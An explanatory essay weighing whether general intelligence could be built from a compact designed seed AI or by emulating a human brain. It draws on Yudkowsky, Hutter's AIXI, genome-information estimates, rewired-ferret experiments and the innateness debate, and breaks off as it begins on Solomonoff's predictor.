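# Whether general intelligence can be engineered from a compact design instead of copied from the human brain

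## What a compact design would be, and what copying the brain would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could do the broad range of mental work people do. Researchers have proposed two ways to build one. Engineers could design a fairly small starting system that learns, or that improves its own workings, until it reaches human ability. Or they could scan a human brain in fine detail and run the result as software. The AI systems now in commercial use were built in a way closer to the first. People wrote a training program, which produced most of the rest of the system from enormous amounts of data. Whether that counts as a success for compact design depends on what one includes in "the design".

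### General intelligence

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) described general intelligence as the ability to solve a wide range of problems that people generally regard as requiring human-level intelligence. An ordinary office worker has this kind of ability and can draft a letter, calm an angry customer, find another way home when the trains stop and learn a new accounting package in a week. A pocket calculator lacks it because it can only do arithmetic, even though it beats every living person at long division.

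Researchers disagree about how wide the range of tasks must be and how good the performance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the test batteries psychologists use on people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human yardsticks altogether because human cognition, it argues, is not general in any meaningful way. That may well be a fair objection to the word "general", but it matters less when comparing a designed mind with a copied one. A copied brain would have human breadth by construction, so the fair test of a designed system is whether it matches that breadth, and the median person is a good enough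 standard for this.

### Architecture and content

Two babies, one born in Osaka and one in Lagos, start life with much the same architecture, meaning the structure of the brain and the rules by which experience changes it. Ten years later, one speaks Japanese and the other Yoruba. Their languages are content, as is every fact, skill and concept they have learned.

The same split applies to machines. An AI system's architecture is the fixed structure and learning rules it starts with, and its content is whatever it holds after learning or being taught. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction, comparing a program's source code to DNA and its memory state to lifetime experience. They also warn against comparing across this divide, as when an untrained system is compared with a trained one. A fair comparison is between two learning methods, or between two systems that have received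 the same training data.

### Designing a mind and copying one

Seed AI is a proposal to design intelligence from an understanding of how it works, much as a clockmaker who understands pendulums and gears can design a new clock, perhaps simpler than an existing one. Brain emulation is a proposal to copy the brain without needing that understanding, as someone with very good instruments could measure every part of a clock and cut duplicates.

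Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. "Recursive" means that each improvement makes the system better at finding the next. Ordinary learning adds content, as when a clerk memorises another hundred customers' names. A seed AI would change how it works, like a clerk who redesigns a slow filing system and uses the hours saved to redesign it again. It would begin well below human ability, and Yudkowsky expected it to contribute modestly at first, by improving small parts of itself for which the programmers had supplied a clear measure of success.

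Later writers have used the term "seed AI" both more broadly and more narrowly. The entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a program that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, note that many authors mean only software improvements, and they extend the term to include hardware. Genewein and colleagues use "recursive improvement" more loosely still, for any mechanism by which AI systems help to improve AI, including producing better training data for the next model. A language model that helps its makers write code for its successor would qualify, but it would not be a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense unless somebody had designed it to understand and modify itself.

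Brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's function from a detailed scan of it. The standard account is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which distinguishes emulation from simulation. For example, a remake of an old video game uses new code to imitate how the game looked and played, while an emulator reproduces the workings of the old console so that the original game runs on a modern computer, faults included. The emulator tracks the contents of the console's memory and the steps of its processor but ignores the electric currents in its wires. Sandberg and Bostrom say a crucial issue is which properties of a brain must be reproduced, like the memory contents, and which can be ignored, like the currents.

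Brain emulation is attractive because it may require so little theory. Its proponents hypothesise that an emulator's builders would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes from one moment to the next. They would not need to know why any given piece of cortex is organised as it is.

### Three senses of "compact"

People who call a design for intelligence compact may mean that the program someone has to write is short, that the system stores little once it has finished learning (for a neural network, that the trained model is small), or that it uses little computing power. A design can easily be compact in one of these senses but not in another.

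In a hypothetical board game, the player to move always has ten legal moves and every game ends after twenty moves in all, so there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible games. One programmer writes forty lines of code that play out every possible game before choosing a move. The program stores almost nothing, but at a billion games a second its opening move takes about three thousand years. A second programmer runs that search once, records the best move for every position along the way, and writes a few lines that look up the answer. This program is even shorter and plays instantly, but its table has about eleven billion billion entries, assuming that different sequences of moves never reach the same position. At one byte each, they would fill eleven million one-terabyte disks. A third programmer hires a champion and spends two years turning her advice into 200,000 lines of rules. This program needs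 no such table and runs on a phone, although it will sometimes lose.

Each of these programs is small on some measure and very large on another. The second also shows why computing power needs two entries, one for preparation and one for use, because the three thousand years of computation still take place, but before the first game. For neural networks, the computation used in preparation is usually called training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

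Hutter's own theory resembles the first programmer's search, taken to the limit. His idealised agent, AIXI, considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total of future reward. The definition fits on one line, which is about as compact as a design can be, but no finite amount of computing power is enough to carry it out exactly. A machine could produce a series of approximations that eventually settles on the right action, but in general it could not tell when that had happened. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an introduction to the theory, Hutter calls this incomputability the model's major drawback.

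*Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, compares the information in the human genome with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring. The genome has roughly 3 billion base pairs, at two bits each, or about 6 billion bits. Nielsen estimates that even a coarse description of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take around 70 quadrillion bits, more than ten million times as much. The genome is therefore too small to list every connection, and must instead specify something much shorter, from which growth and experience produce the rest. A brain emulation would start from the long description, whereas a designer hopes to find an equivalent of the short one.

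"Compact" can also suggest low ability, which is separate from size. A seed AI would begin weak, but Yudkowsky insisted that a primitive mind need not have a simple architecture. It could be much less capable than a human and still take an enormous amount of careful design.

### How a neural network gets its abilities

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers of connected units that loosely resemble neurons. The strength of each connection is a number, called a weight or parameter. A large language model, a network that works with text, has billions or trillions of parameters, and nobody knows how to choose good values for them in advance. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how developers instead start with random values, give the network a snippet of text and have it predict the next word. Suppose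 the snippet is "she poured milk into her" and the network assigns "coffee" a probability of 2 percent. If the next word was in fact "coffee", a separate algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have made that answer more likely, and nudges the parameter in that direction. This might raise the probability to 2.01 percent. Training repeats this step trillions of times.

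Prediction alone gives a model broad knowledge but does not make it a good assistant or problem solver. Developers therefore add further training, often with reward, a number used in training to make some behaviour more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this number may reflect human preferences between outputs, or it may come from checking answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. If a model tries a problem many times and the checker scores each attempt 1 or 0, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like those that scored 1 more likely. The training process applies reward from outside the model, which does not settle whether the finished model has anything like a desire for it.

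The makers write the layout of the network, the training algorithm and the scoring rules, and they choose the data, but they do not write the procedures by which the finished model answers a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its models learn their own strategies during training and that its researchers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg made the same point to Quanta Magazine by comparing a model to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without any idea of how it works.

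A neural network's layout and training algorithm are architecture, and its learned parameter values are content. Despite the name, a neural network is not a brain emulation, because its inventors borrowed a general idea from biology and nobody set the weights by scanning a brain.

### Four positions and two disagreements

Yudkowsky argued, first in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) and then in the 2002 paper, that people could deliberately design a seed AI, a set of cooperating subsystems that would start out crude and take a growing part in its own construction. Hutter holds that ideal intelligent behaviour follows from one short principle of learning and planning. Nielsen is sympathetic and hopeful, but doubts that anyone will find a working program of under a thousand lines. Sandberg and Bostrom present brain emulation as a very difficult but well-defined engineering goal. The economist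 Robin Hanson, who took part in the workshop behind their report, has written since the 1990s about the economic effects of brains that can be copied. Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, a decades-long project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, held that intelligence is mostly a large stock of accumulated knowledge, and Hanson takes a similar view.

Hanson's two views fit together. If most of what makes a mind capable is content that took a very long time to gather, then copying a brain that already has that content is an obvious shortcut.

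Much of the disagreement is about how much has to be built in. At one extreme, Hutter describes AIXI as "born" with essentially no knowledge of the world, only a universal method for learning and planning. He concedes that a robot with such a brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. Yudkowsky wanted much more architecture, with many specialised parts that depend on one another as organs do, but he expected the system to help build up its own content. Lenat thought people had to supply content in bulk before a machine could learn much for itself. An emulation would start with both the architecture and the content of one particular adult's brain, whether or not anybody could say which parts mattered.

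They also differ on what must drive choice. A person who touches a hot stove pulls away before any reasoning. The same person may book a dentist's appointment despite fear, because of a goal months ahead. Human behaviour relies on both kinds of control, but it is not obvious that a designed mind needs both. An explicit goal system, which represents desired outcomes and ranks actions by their predicted effect on them, might be enough. Or perhaps no mind can cope with the real world without emotion-like mechanisms, which redirect attention, learning or choice without explicit reasoning from goals, whether or not the system feels anything. An emulation would inherit the human mixture, while designers have to decide what to include. Yudkowsky treated many of the differences between human and AI psychology as design decisions. Hutter gave his agent a single reward signal to maximise, but left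 open whether curiosity would need an extra reward and whether self-preservation can be learned or must be partly innate. Designers must build in any indispensable mechanism that learning does not supply, and each one makes the shortest workable design a little longer.

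## The case for a designed seed AI

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argued that the human brain shows signs of having been built by natural selection, which has no foresight, and that people, who can plan ahead, could assemble a mind in a different and better order. He expected the first version to be weak and its design to be large.

### How natural selection builds

A mutation spreads only if it helps its carriers now, in combination with genes that most of the population already has. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary species in which the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each depend on a separate gene, and each gene occurs in a fifth of the population. Only one newborn in 3,125 would have a complete eye, so selection would have almost no working eyes to favour. Complex organs therefore evolve piece by piece, and each piece must be useful before the next one arrives.

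Programmers routinely refactor their code, which means rewriting a program's internal structure without changing what the program does, but natural selection cannot do this. Yudkowsky's example of something that badly needs refactoring is the genetic code. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and the 64 possible triplets, called codons, stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many codons are synonyms. Giving a spare codon a new amino acid would allow new kinds of protein, but it would also put that amino acid into every existing protein whose gene uses the codon, which would wreck the organism. The change could work only if millions of codons across the genome switched to synonyms at the same moment. A programmer could make the equivalent change to a text file with find-and-replace, but natural selection has no way to make all those substitutions at once.

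General intelligence evolved last. Yudkowsky estimates that modern humans have existed for 50,000 to 100,000 years, which is long enough to adjust existing traits but hardly enough to evolve complex new machinery. Nearly all of the brain evolved in animals that did not reason deliberately, and its older systems are poorly suited to deliberate reasoning. For example, a student cannot memorize a page of irregular verbs just by deciding to, and has to read it over and over.

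The brain also had to work with slow parts. A neuron fires about 200 times a second at most, so anything the brain does within a second takes at most about 200 steps in a row, however many neurons work side by side. A computer chip can take billions of steps in that time but does far fewer things at once. Yudkowsky concluded that a bold designer, instead of imitating human memory, for example, might ask what memory would look like if it had evolved on chips.

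### Starting with a complete but primitive mind

Human designers can plan several parts together, including parts that are useless alone, and can leave room for others they mean to add later. In Yudkowsky's view, this lets them reverse the order evolution followed. Our ancestors had very complex brains before they had general intelligence. An AI project could begin with crude versions of all the necessary parts, already working together, and elaborate them from there. Even slight intelligence in the whole system could then help to improve the parts.

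Yudkowsky did not think self-improvement would remove the need for design work. At first the AI would do little more for its own code than an optimising compiler, which makes programs run faster without changing their purpose. Later it might invent and test small algorithms while the programmers still supplied nearly all the important ideas. Only after that would its improvements make it noticeably better at finding more. Yudkowsky compared this with human culture, where each discovery makes the next one easier but the brains making the discoveries stay much the same, whereas a seed AI would also improve its own ability to make discoveries. He admitted that nobody knew how capable a system must be before each round of improvements reliably leads to another, or how fast it would then advance.

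Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to have one early advantage, in programming. People recognize a tilted chess pawn as the same pawn without thinking, but they have no such perception of computer code. He likened a programmer to a blind painter who puts down one pixel at a time. If designers gave an AI a built-in sense for code, it might see at a glance that two very different-looking programs do the same calculation. It could then overtake people at programming while still behind them at most other things.

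### Five levels, followed through one example

Most of the paper describes the mind that would have to exist before any of this could begin. Yudkowsky divides it into five levels, each resting on the one below: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. His billiard-ball world and his game of finding the right key for a lock can be combined into one example that covers all five. In this example, an AI's whole world is a simulated billiard table. Only some of the balls open a lock when touched, and the AI has to discover which ones.

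The code is what the programmers type. It includes the records of each ball's position, speed and colour, and the routines that process those records, but nothing at this level amounts to knowledge about balls.

A sensory modality is a built-in system of perception, like human sight or hearing. On the billiard table, it would track a rolling ball as one continuing object and pick out clusters of balls. It must also run in reverse, from features back to pictures, so that the AI can imagine a ball that is not there. Yudkowsky thought human vision also runs in both directions. He points out that in cats, roughly ten times as many nerve fibres run from the visual cortex back to the relay station that feeds it as run forwards, though he concedes that neuroscientists had no agreed explanation for the backward fibres.

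The AI learns concepts from experience. After trying different balls on a lock, it notices that the ones that opened it have colours bunched closely together compared with the rest. It stores the centre and spread of that bunch as its concept of red. The stored concept has to let the AI recognise a red ball, and also turn an imagined ball red while keeping its shape and shading. Yudkowsky thought the hard part, which he did not solve, was finding a form of storage that can do both and that a machine can learn from experience without too much computation.

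A thought combines concepts for a single occasion. "The red ball behind the big one will open the lock" describes a situation that may never come up again, and it changes what the AI imagines. Deliberation is a series of such thoughts directed at a goal. The AI might realise that the big ball is in the way, imagine pushing it aside, foresee that it would roll back, and choose to go round it. If the lock then stays shut, the AI tries to explain why its prediction failed and looks for a better rule, perhaps that only small red balls work.

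Yudkowsky thought AI's most damaging mistake was building the upper levels without the lower ones. He imagines researchers who do not know how a computer adds and try to give a machine arithmetic by entering facts such as 21 + 16 = 37. To cover every pair of 32-bit numbers, they would need about eighteen billion billion entries, and they might well conclude that addition takes a vast amount of common sense. A circuit that adds bit by bit needs none of those entries. He admits that the analogy does not prove real AI projects failed for this reason.

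It does show why he wanted the AI to form its own concepts. If programmers write a detector that counts billiard balls, it will not count groups of balls, sounds, or the AI's own thoughts unless they remember to extend it to each. An AI that had learned "five" by pairing things one to one with a remembered set could use the same procedure for all of them. It could also recognize "more than five" by checking that the new group had at least one item left over after the pairing.

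### How large the design would be

Yudkowsky did not think intelligence was simple. He blamed much of AI's disappointing record on what he called physics envy, the search for a single principle that would explain intelligence the way one equation can explain many physical phenomena. He argued that knowing the brain consists of neurons does not explain how it thinks, just as knowing a bicycle consists of atoms does not tell anyone how to build one.

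Yudkowsky thought physics envy also led researchers to discard useful methods, because they treated each one as a candidate for the one true answer and dropped it when it fell short. Lenat's program Eurisko, which rewrote its own rules of thumb, produced striking but disputed results in the early 1980s, yet later systems hardly used its methods. The tools that survived, such as search trees and neural networks, were ones a programmer could use without building anything else around them. Yudkowsky granted that people could train a neural network on many kinds of problems, but he did not think this made it generally intelligent or a substitute for a complete mind.

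He saw the mind as more like a body with organs. The heart isn't specialized for any one task, such as hunting, but an animal can't do anything without it. He expected a designed mind to need a similar set of interdependent parts, "of roughly the same order of complexity" as the human system but less messy.

The seed is small only in comparison with what it would grow into. A year earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had distinguished between bounded architecture and open-ended content. Human genes hold a limited amount of information about how to wire the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories. The hippocampus then encodes a lifetime of memories that are not in the genes. Similarly, the designers of a seed AI would have to specify how it forms concepts, but not every concept it will ever have.

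A bounded program could still be long, however. Yudkowsky puts human DNA at 750 megabytes, which is Nielsen's 6 billion bits in another unit. At fifty characters a line, that would be fifteen million lines of program text. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but even a tenth of that figure would be a big software project. The bound also applies only to the program. What the system learned could grow without limit, and Yudkowsky expected the system to need a great deal of computing power. He thought the task that used the most might be comparing what the AI was currently perceiving or imagining with all of its concepts.

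### The risk in tidying up

A designer who wants a mind simpler than the brain must decide which of the brain's features are necessary. Yudkowsky advised designers to be anxious about this decision. For example, he cites research on the abilities that patients lose together after brain damage, which suggested that the brain circuitry for recognising faces also helps people acquire any very fine visual skill, such as a jeweller's skill at judging stones. An engineer who left out face recognition because it seemed useful only to a social animal, and not to an early AI, might also remove the capacity for visual expertise.

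His second example is the senses, which many early AI researchers left out so they could work directly with symbols and logic. Yudkowsky did not think this was absurd. Natural selection may have routed abstract thought through the visual system because that system was already there, so the human arrangement does not prove that thinking requires sight. He also did not accept the failure of AI without senses as proof that intelligence needs them, since AI without legs had failed just as often and that does not show that intelligence needs legs.

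His main argument is that mental pictures let people draw conclusions without a stored rule for each one. Someone who imagines a car overtaking a bus on the road from Leeds to York can see that the car is now nearer to York than the bus. A program with no such pictures needs a rule to reach that conclusion, and more rules for the many others like it. He thinks the early researchers' mistake was to drop the senses without replacing them or asking what they contributed.

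Yudkowsky's own plan took a comparable risk. He wanted to give the early AI purpose-made senses for billiards, a large Go board or computer code instead of human sight. These senses would supply exact data about each simulated world, so the AI could skip the task that occupies most of the machinery of human vision, which is working out what objects are there from the light that reaches the eye. He also wanted explicit goals to replace much of the human system of drives. He called the change of senses dangerous because it moved so far from the biological model, but he argued that imitating human vision without understanding it would be no safer, because the imitators would omit whatever scientists had not yet noticed. This is a good argument against building an artificial visual system from a textbook. It is weaker against brain emulation, since a sufficiently detailed scan would capture the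 unnoticed parts too.

### Whether designers can do better

If Yudkowsky is right about natural selection, designs better than the human brain very probably exist, because a process that cannot plan or reorganise must have missed many of them. This does not show that people can find one. The genetic code is a good example of his point because biologists know what every codon does and can therefore say exactly which changes would have to happen together. Nobody had comparable knowledge of the mind in 2002. Planning several parts at once helps only a designer who knows what the parts are and how to make them, and Yudkowsky called his paper descriptive rather than constructive.

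Yudkowsky also conceded that natural selection had probably put far more design effort into the simpler parts of the brain than any reasonably sized team of programmers could. Human vision, for instance, is sharp at the centre and coarse at the edges. A visual cortex with full sharpness everywhere would need 10,000 times as many cells. The evolved design is better, but Yudkowsky advised programmers not to copy it in an early AI because it would complicate everything else they had to design. Evolved systems also usually tolerate small errors, whereas one wrong character can crash a human-written program.

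Building a seed AI partly avoids the need to match natural selection, because designers would only have to produce a mind good enough to share the remaining work. But they would have to reach that point without its help, since there is no general intelligence until all the parts function together. Yudkowsky described getting that far as a heroic feat in itself. He also allowed that some barrier might stop human designers from achieving what DNA achieves, though he gave no reason to expect one. Nobody has built the system he described, so his account of how it would improve itself has never been tested directly.

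Yudkowsky also gives little attention to automated search, an option between planning a mind and waiting for one to evolve. Natural selection produced general intelligence without any understanding, which suggests that engineers might be able to produce it through a search of their own. He considered using artificial evolution to tune well-defined parts of the AI, but he saw little point in relying on unintelligent trial and error when the aim was to build an intelligence. The training of today's commercial AI systems is much closer to automated search than to his plan. His criticisms of natural selection apply only partly to training, because it can change billions of parameters in a single coordinated step and engineers can reorganise the network before the next run. Planning a mind may therefore not work better than training one, even if it works better than natural selection.

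### What Yudkowsky later thought

Yudkowsky soon disowned much of his early work. In a notice on his personal website, he called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" and told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That includes *Creating Friendly AI* but not the 2002 paper, which he published as a book chapter in 2007.

His other retractions were mostly about what goals an AI should have and what would happen if it had different ones. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of the objective a friendly AI should have. He joked that the new text should last until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added a note that the insight had taken two days. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that he saw how badly he had gone wrong in late 2002, when he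 looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done.

Yudkowsky still believed that people should design a self-improving AI from an understanding of how it works. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written during his 2008 debate with Hanson, he hoped for one "built using deep insight", but he now asked much more of its designers. They would need techniques strong enough to guarantee that the AI's values survived a billion successive self-modifications.

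## The case for one simple learning algorithm

Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's disappointing record on physics envy, the desire for theories as simple as those in physics, but other researchers think that a single learning algorithm may account for most of what the human brain does. If they are right, people could build a general intelligence by finding that algorithm, or another as good, and supplying enough data and computing power. Their case draws on biology and on mathematics, where an ideal learner can be defined in one line.

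### What fits in a genome

In an appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen estimates how much genetic information separates people from chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits at two bits each. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain, but Nielsen assumes half. Those 125 million bits hold about as much information as 25 million words of English, or thirty times the text of the King James Bible. His coarse description of the brain's connections would take about 70 quadrillion bits, more than 500 million times as many.

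Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, reaches the same conclusion with a different calculation. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing where 100 trillion connections go would take 3.7 quadrillion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genes to specify each one, but human genes can only supply rules for growing the wiring. A rule as short as "connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours" could wire a grid of any size, although the grid would not do anything very interesting.

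This shows that genes cannot list the wiring, but it is weaker evidence for a simple algorithm. The 125 million bits measure only the difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes. A software update can be a thousandth of the size of the program it changes, but it is useless without that program. Nielsen concedes that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in the genes that people and chimpanzees share, though he guesses that it does not. Zador leans the other way because he sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle that a mouse brain lacks. If Zador is right, the relevant part of the genome may be much larger than Nielsen's figure, up to the whole genome's 6 billion bits.

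Some of the information also comes from outside the genes. A genome works only inside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it, just as a recipe can be short if it begins "make a white sauce" and the cook knows how. The child then needs years of food, company and conversation. An engineer who copied only what the genome contributes would have to find substitutes for the rest.

A short description may also be hard to find. A thief who knows that a safe's combination has only eight digits still has a hundred million combinations to try.

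Nielsen's 125 million bits would fill about 300,000 lines of program text at fifty characters a line, which is consistent with his doubt that a thousand-line program will ever be enough. He still recommends searching for a very simple algorithm. He argues that researchers who expect to find one will try more ideas and may learn enough to write the longer program that works. He also quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said during a 1980s debate on AI that some of the promised developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

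### The rewired ferrets

Different areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, handle sight, hearing and other functions. If all of them run the same learning algorithm, an area that normally handles sound should be able to learn to handle sight. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) came close to testing this in ferrets.

Researchers operated on the brains of six ferrets one day after birth. They destroyed one of the places in the midbrain where nerve fibres from the eyes normally end, and cut the nerves that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. The researchers had left its connection to the auditory cortex intact, so as the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex received signals from their eyes. Eleven other ferrets served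 as controls.

In a normal visual cortex, neurons respond most strongly to edges at a particular tilt, and neurons tuned to the same tilt sit together in patches that form a regular map. Once the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them stripes at various tilts and recorded slight changes in how much light the active tissue reflected. The auditory cortex of the rewired animals had developed a map of this kind, and its neurons were as selective for tilt as those in a normal visual cortex. Its long-range connections had also shifted part of the way towards the pattern found in a normal visual cortex. In two normal ferrets, the auditory cortex did not respond to the stripes.

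The rewired map was cruder than a normal one, with larger and less regular patches. Pinwheel centres, the points where patches for all the different tilts meet, were only a quarter as dense as in a normal map.

The same laboratory also trained rewired ferrets to respond in one way to lights and in another to sounds, then showed them lights that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights, and mostly lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though not as well as ferrets using normal vision.

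Makin and Krakauer (2023) draw a narrow conclusion from these results in *Against cortical reorganisation*. An animal can tell a light from a sound without sensing tilt, so this test did not show that the ferrets used their new map. The auditory and visual areas also have similar circuits to begin with. Both receive signals from the thalamus in the same layer, amplify them through local feedback and sharpen them by inhibiting neighbouring cells. The prefrontal cortex, which is not a sensory area, has a different layout, and nobody knows what would have happened if the fibres had led there.

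This is a good objection to the idea that any piece of cortex can take on any job. But Makin and Krakauer prefer the explanation that two sensory areas perform much the same operations on whatever input they receive, which is close to what supporters of a single algorithm believe. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that sight and hearing share a learning method, at least early in life, but little evidence about language or planning.

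### The brain as a universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell built a theory of the whole brain on evidence of this kind. In the LessWrong essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) proposes that a newborn brain has three main components: a rough initial layout that makes some things easier to learn than others, a simple built-in measure of what is good or bad for the animal, and a general learning algorithm. Cannell also allows for a small library of simple innate circuits. In this theory, an adult's abilities to recognise faces, speak, reason and plan are all learned.

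Cannell contrasts this with a view that the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised, that the mind is a collection of specialised programs that each evolved to solve a particular problem, such as choosing a mate or watching for predators. The two sides disagree about how many of the mind's procedures are already in the genes. Cannell puts the learned share of an adult mind at 99.999 percent, but he gives no measurement to support such an exact figure.

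He argues more convincingly that a large brain area is not necessarily complicated to specify. The primary visual cortex contains about 200 million neurons, but it may need no more genetic instructions than a much smaller region, because a growing brain can repeat one pattern many times.

Besides the ferrets, Cannell cites blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening for the echoes, which they process partly in brain areas that sighted people use for vision. Makin and Krakauer are sceptical of such findings. They argue that areas that look purely visual may receive some sound and touch signals in everyone, and that blindness may simply strengthen these signals. They add that the effect occurs mostly in higher areas, which seem to handle several senses in sighted people too.

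One reader of the essay objected that brain areas specialise in the same tasks in nearly everybody, and that damage to one area can leave a person unable to recognise faces. Cannell replied, correctly, that damage to any area destroys whatever it has learned, so such injuries do not favour either theory. The consistent layout is harder to explain, although the ferret experiment suggests that an area's job depends on the nerves that lead to it. In that case the routes of the nerves are innate, and a designer who wanted a similar system would have to specify them or find a substitute.

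### The genome as source code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steve Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, compares the genome to the complete source code for training and running an AI system, such as one that plays Pac-Man. A human lifetime of learning corresponds to training the system, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to what the trained system does. In this analogy, evolution's only counterpart is the engineers who write the code.

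Byrnes argues that engineers can design the learning algorithm themselves, without an automated search. Automated search suits programs that are extremely complicated but quick to run. A program that recognises trucks in photographs, for example, must capture many details of shape and colour, but a computer can test it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer for a single trial, but it relies on a few general ideas, such as that things often consist of other things and that whatever has happened before is likely to happen again. People invented all the well-known learning algorithms directly, and Byrnes expects them to invent the one that leads to AGI.

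This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a list of human inventions would leave out any learning algorithm too complicated for people to invent. Byrnes's example of GPT-3 is stronger. OpenAI's 2020 language model acquired a good deal of common sense from a simple algorithm and the simple objective of predicting text.

The analogy holds even if some of the code is not a learning algorithm. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes treats the brain as a learning system plus a mostly hardwired "steering" system that sets its goals and rewards.

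### Innate structure and the genomic bottleneck

Zador accepts that genes hold rules instead of a wiring list, but he thinks the rules build much more than a general learner. Spiders can hunt at birth, and colts can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a pup raised by foster parents of another species still digs the kind its biological parents dig. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them.

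Natural selection tends to favour behaviour that needs little learning. If two species reach the same adult ability, the one that is nearly competent at birth will usually outbreed the one that needs a month of practice. Learning is worth the delay when the right behaviour depends on local or changing facts. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where fruit grows near its home.

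Zador calls the genome's limited capacity a genomic bottleneck. Evolution has accumulated information from the lives of many animals, but an animal can inherit it only as compressed rules for wiring its brain. He suspects that this compression helps, because rules general enough to fit in a genome are also more likely to work in new situations. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than forty times the size of ours, so the human genome could presumably have been larger if that had been useful.

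Zador and Cannell therefore agree that the starting description is small compared with the brain, but they disagree about what it contains. Byrnes compares training a network to one lifetime of learning. Zador argues that training also has to supply what evolution provides, because a network with random initial values lacks the structure that an animal inherits. He mentions a system for answering questions about pictures that needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for about four months to get as many answers. If Zador is right, an engineer who writes only a general learning algorithm can keep the program short, but will need more data and training compute to make up for the missing innate structure.

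Later experiments partly support Zador's view. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), neural networks initially wired from a compressed artificial "genome" performed better at the start than networks with random wiring. Zador had also expected innate wiring to speed up learning, but both kinds of network then improved at the same pace.

### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the search for a single algorithm was a mistake. In the 1970s and 1980s he developed his society of mind theory, in which intelligence comes from many simple and very different processes, none of them intelligent alone. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Minsky writes that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

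Part of his evidence was that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which contribute to different mental activities. Nielsen adds an argument from evolutionary psychology. People in every known culture make music, dance, use pronouns and have taboo words, which suggests to some researchers that particular parts of the brain are innately suited to particular behaviour.

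Nielsen does not find this compelling. He points out that comets, planets and stars move in very different ways, yet Newton explained all of them with one law of gravitation. Common principles may likewise underlie the differences between brain regions, and he thinks neither Minsky nor anyone else has argued convincingly otherwise.

This reply shows that diversity does not rule out a simple principle, but it gives no reason to think there is one. The comparison with astronomy also supports Minsky's view a little. Predicting where Jupiter will be next year requires the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies in the solar system as well as Newton's law. A brain might similarly depend on one learning rule and several hundred inherited settings, such as which regions connect and how quickly each one learns. A designer would then need both the rule and the settings. Minsky and Nielsen could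 both claim to have been right about such a brain, and its description would be much longer than a thousand lines.

### Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI

The mathematical case starts with the question of how an ideal learner would predict the future, not with the brain. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, answered it in the 1960s. His method treats everything observed so far as the output of an unknown computer program. It gives every program that would have produced those observations a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. These weights, known as Solomonoff's prior, favour simple explanations but never exclude a complicated one that fits.

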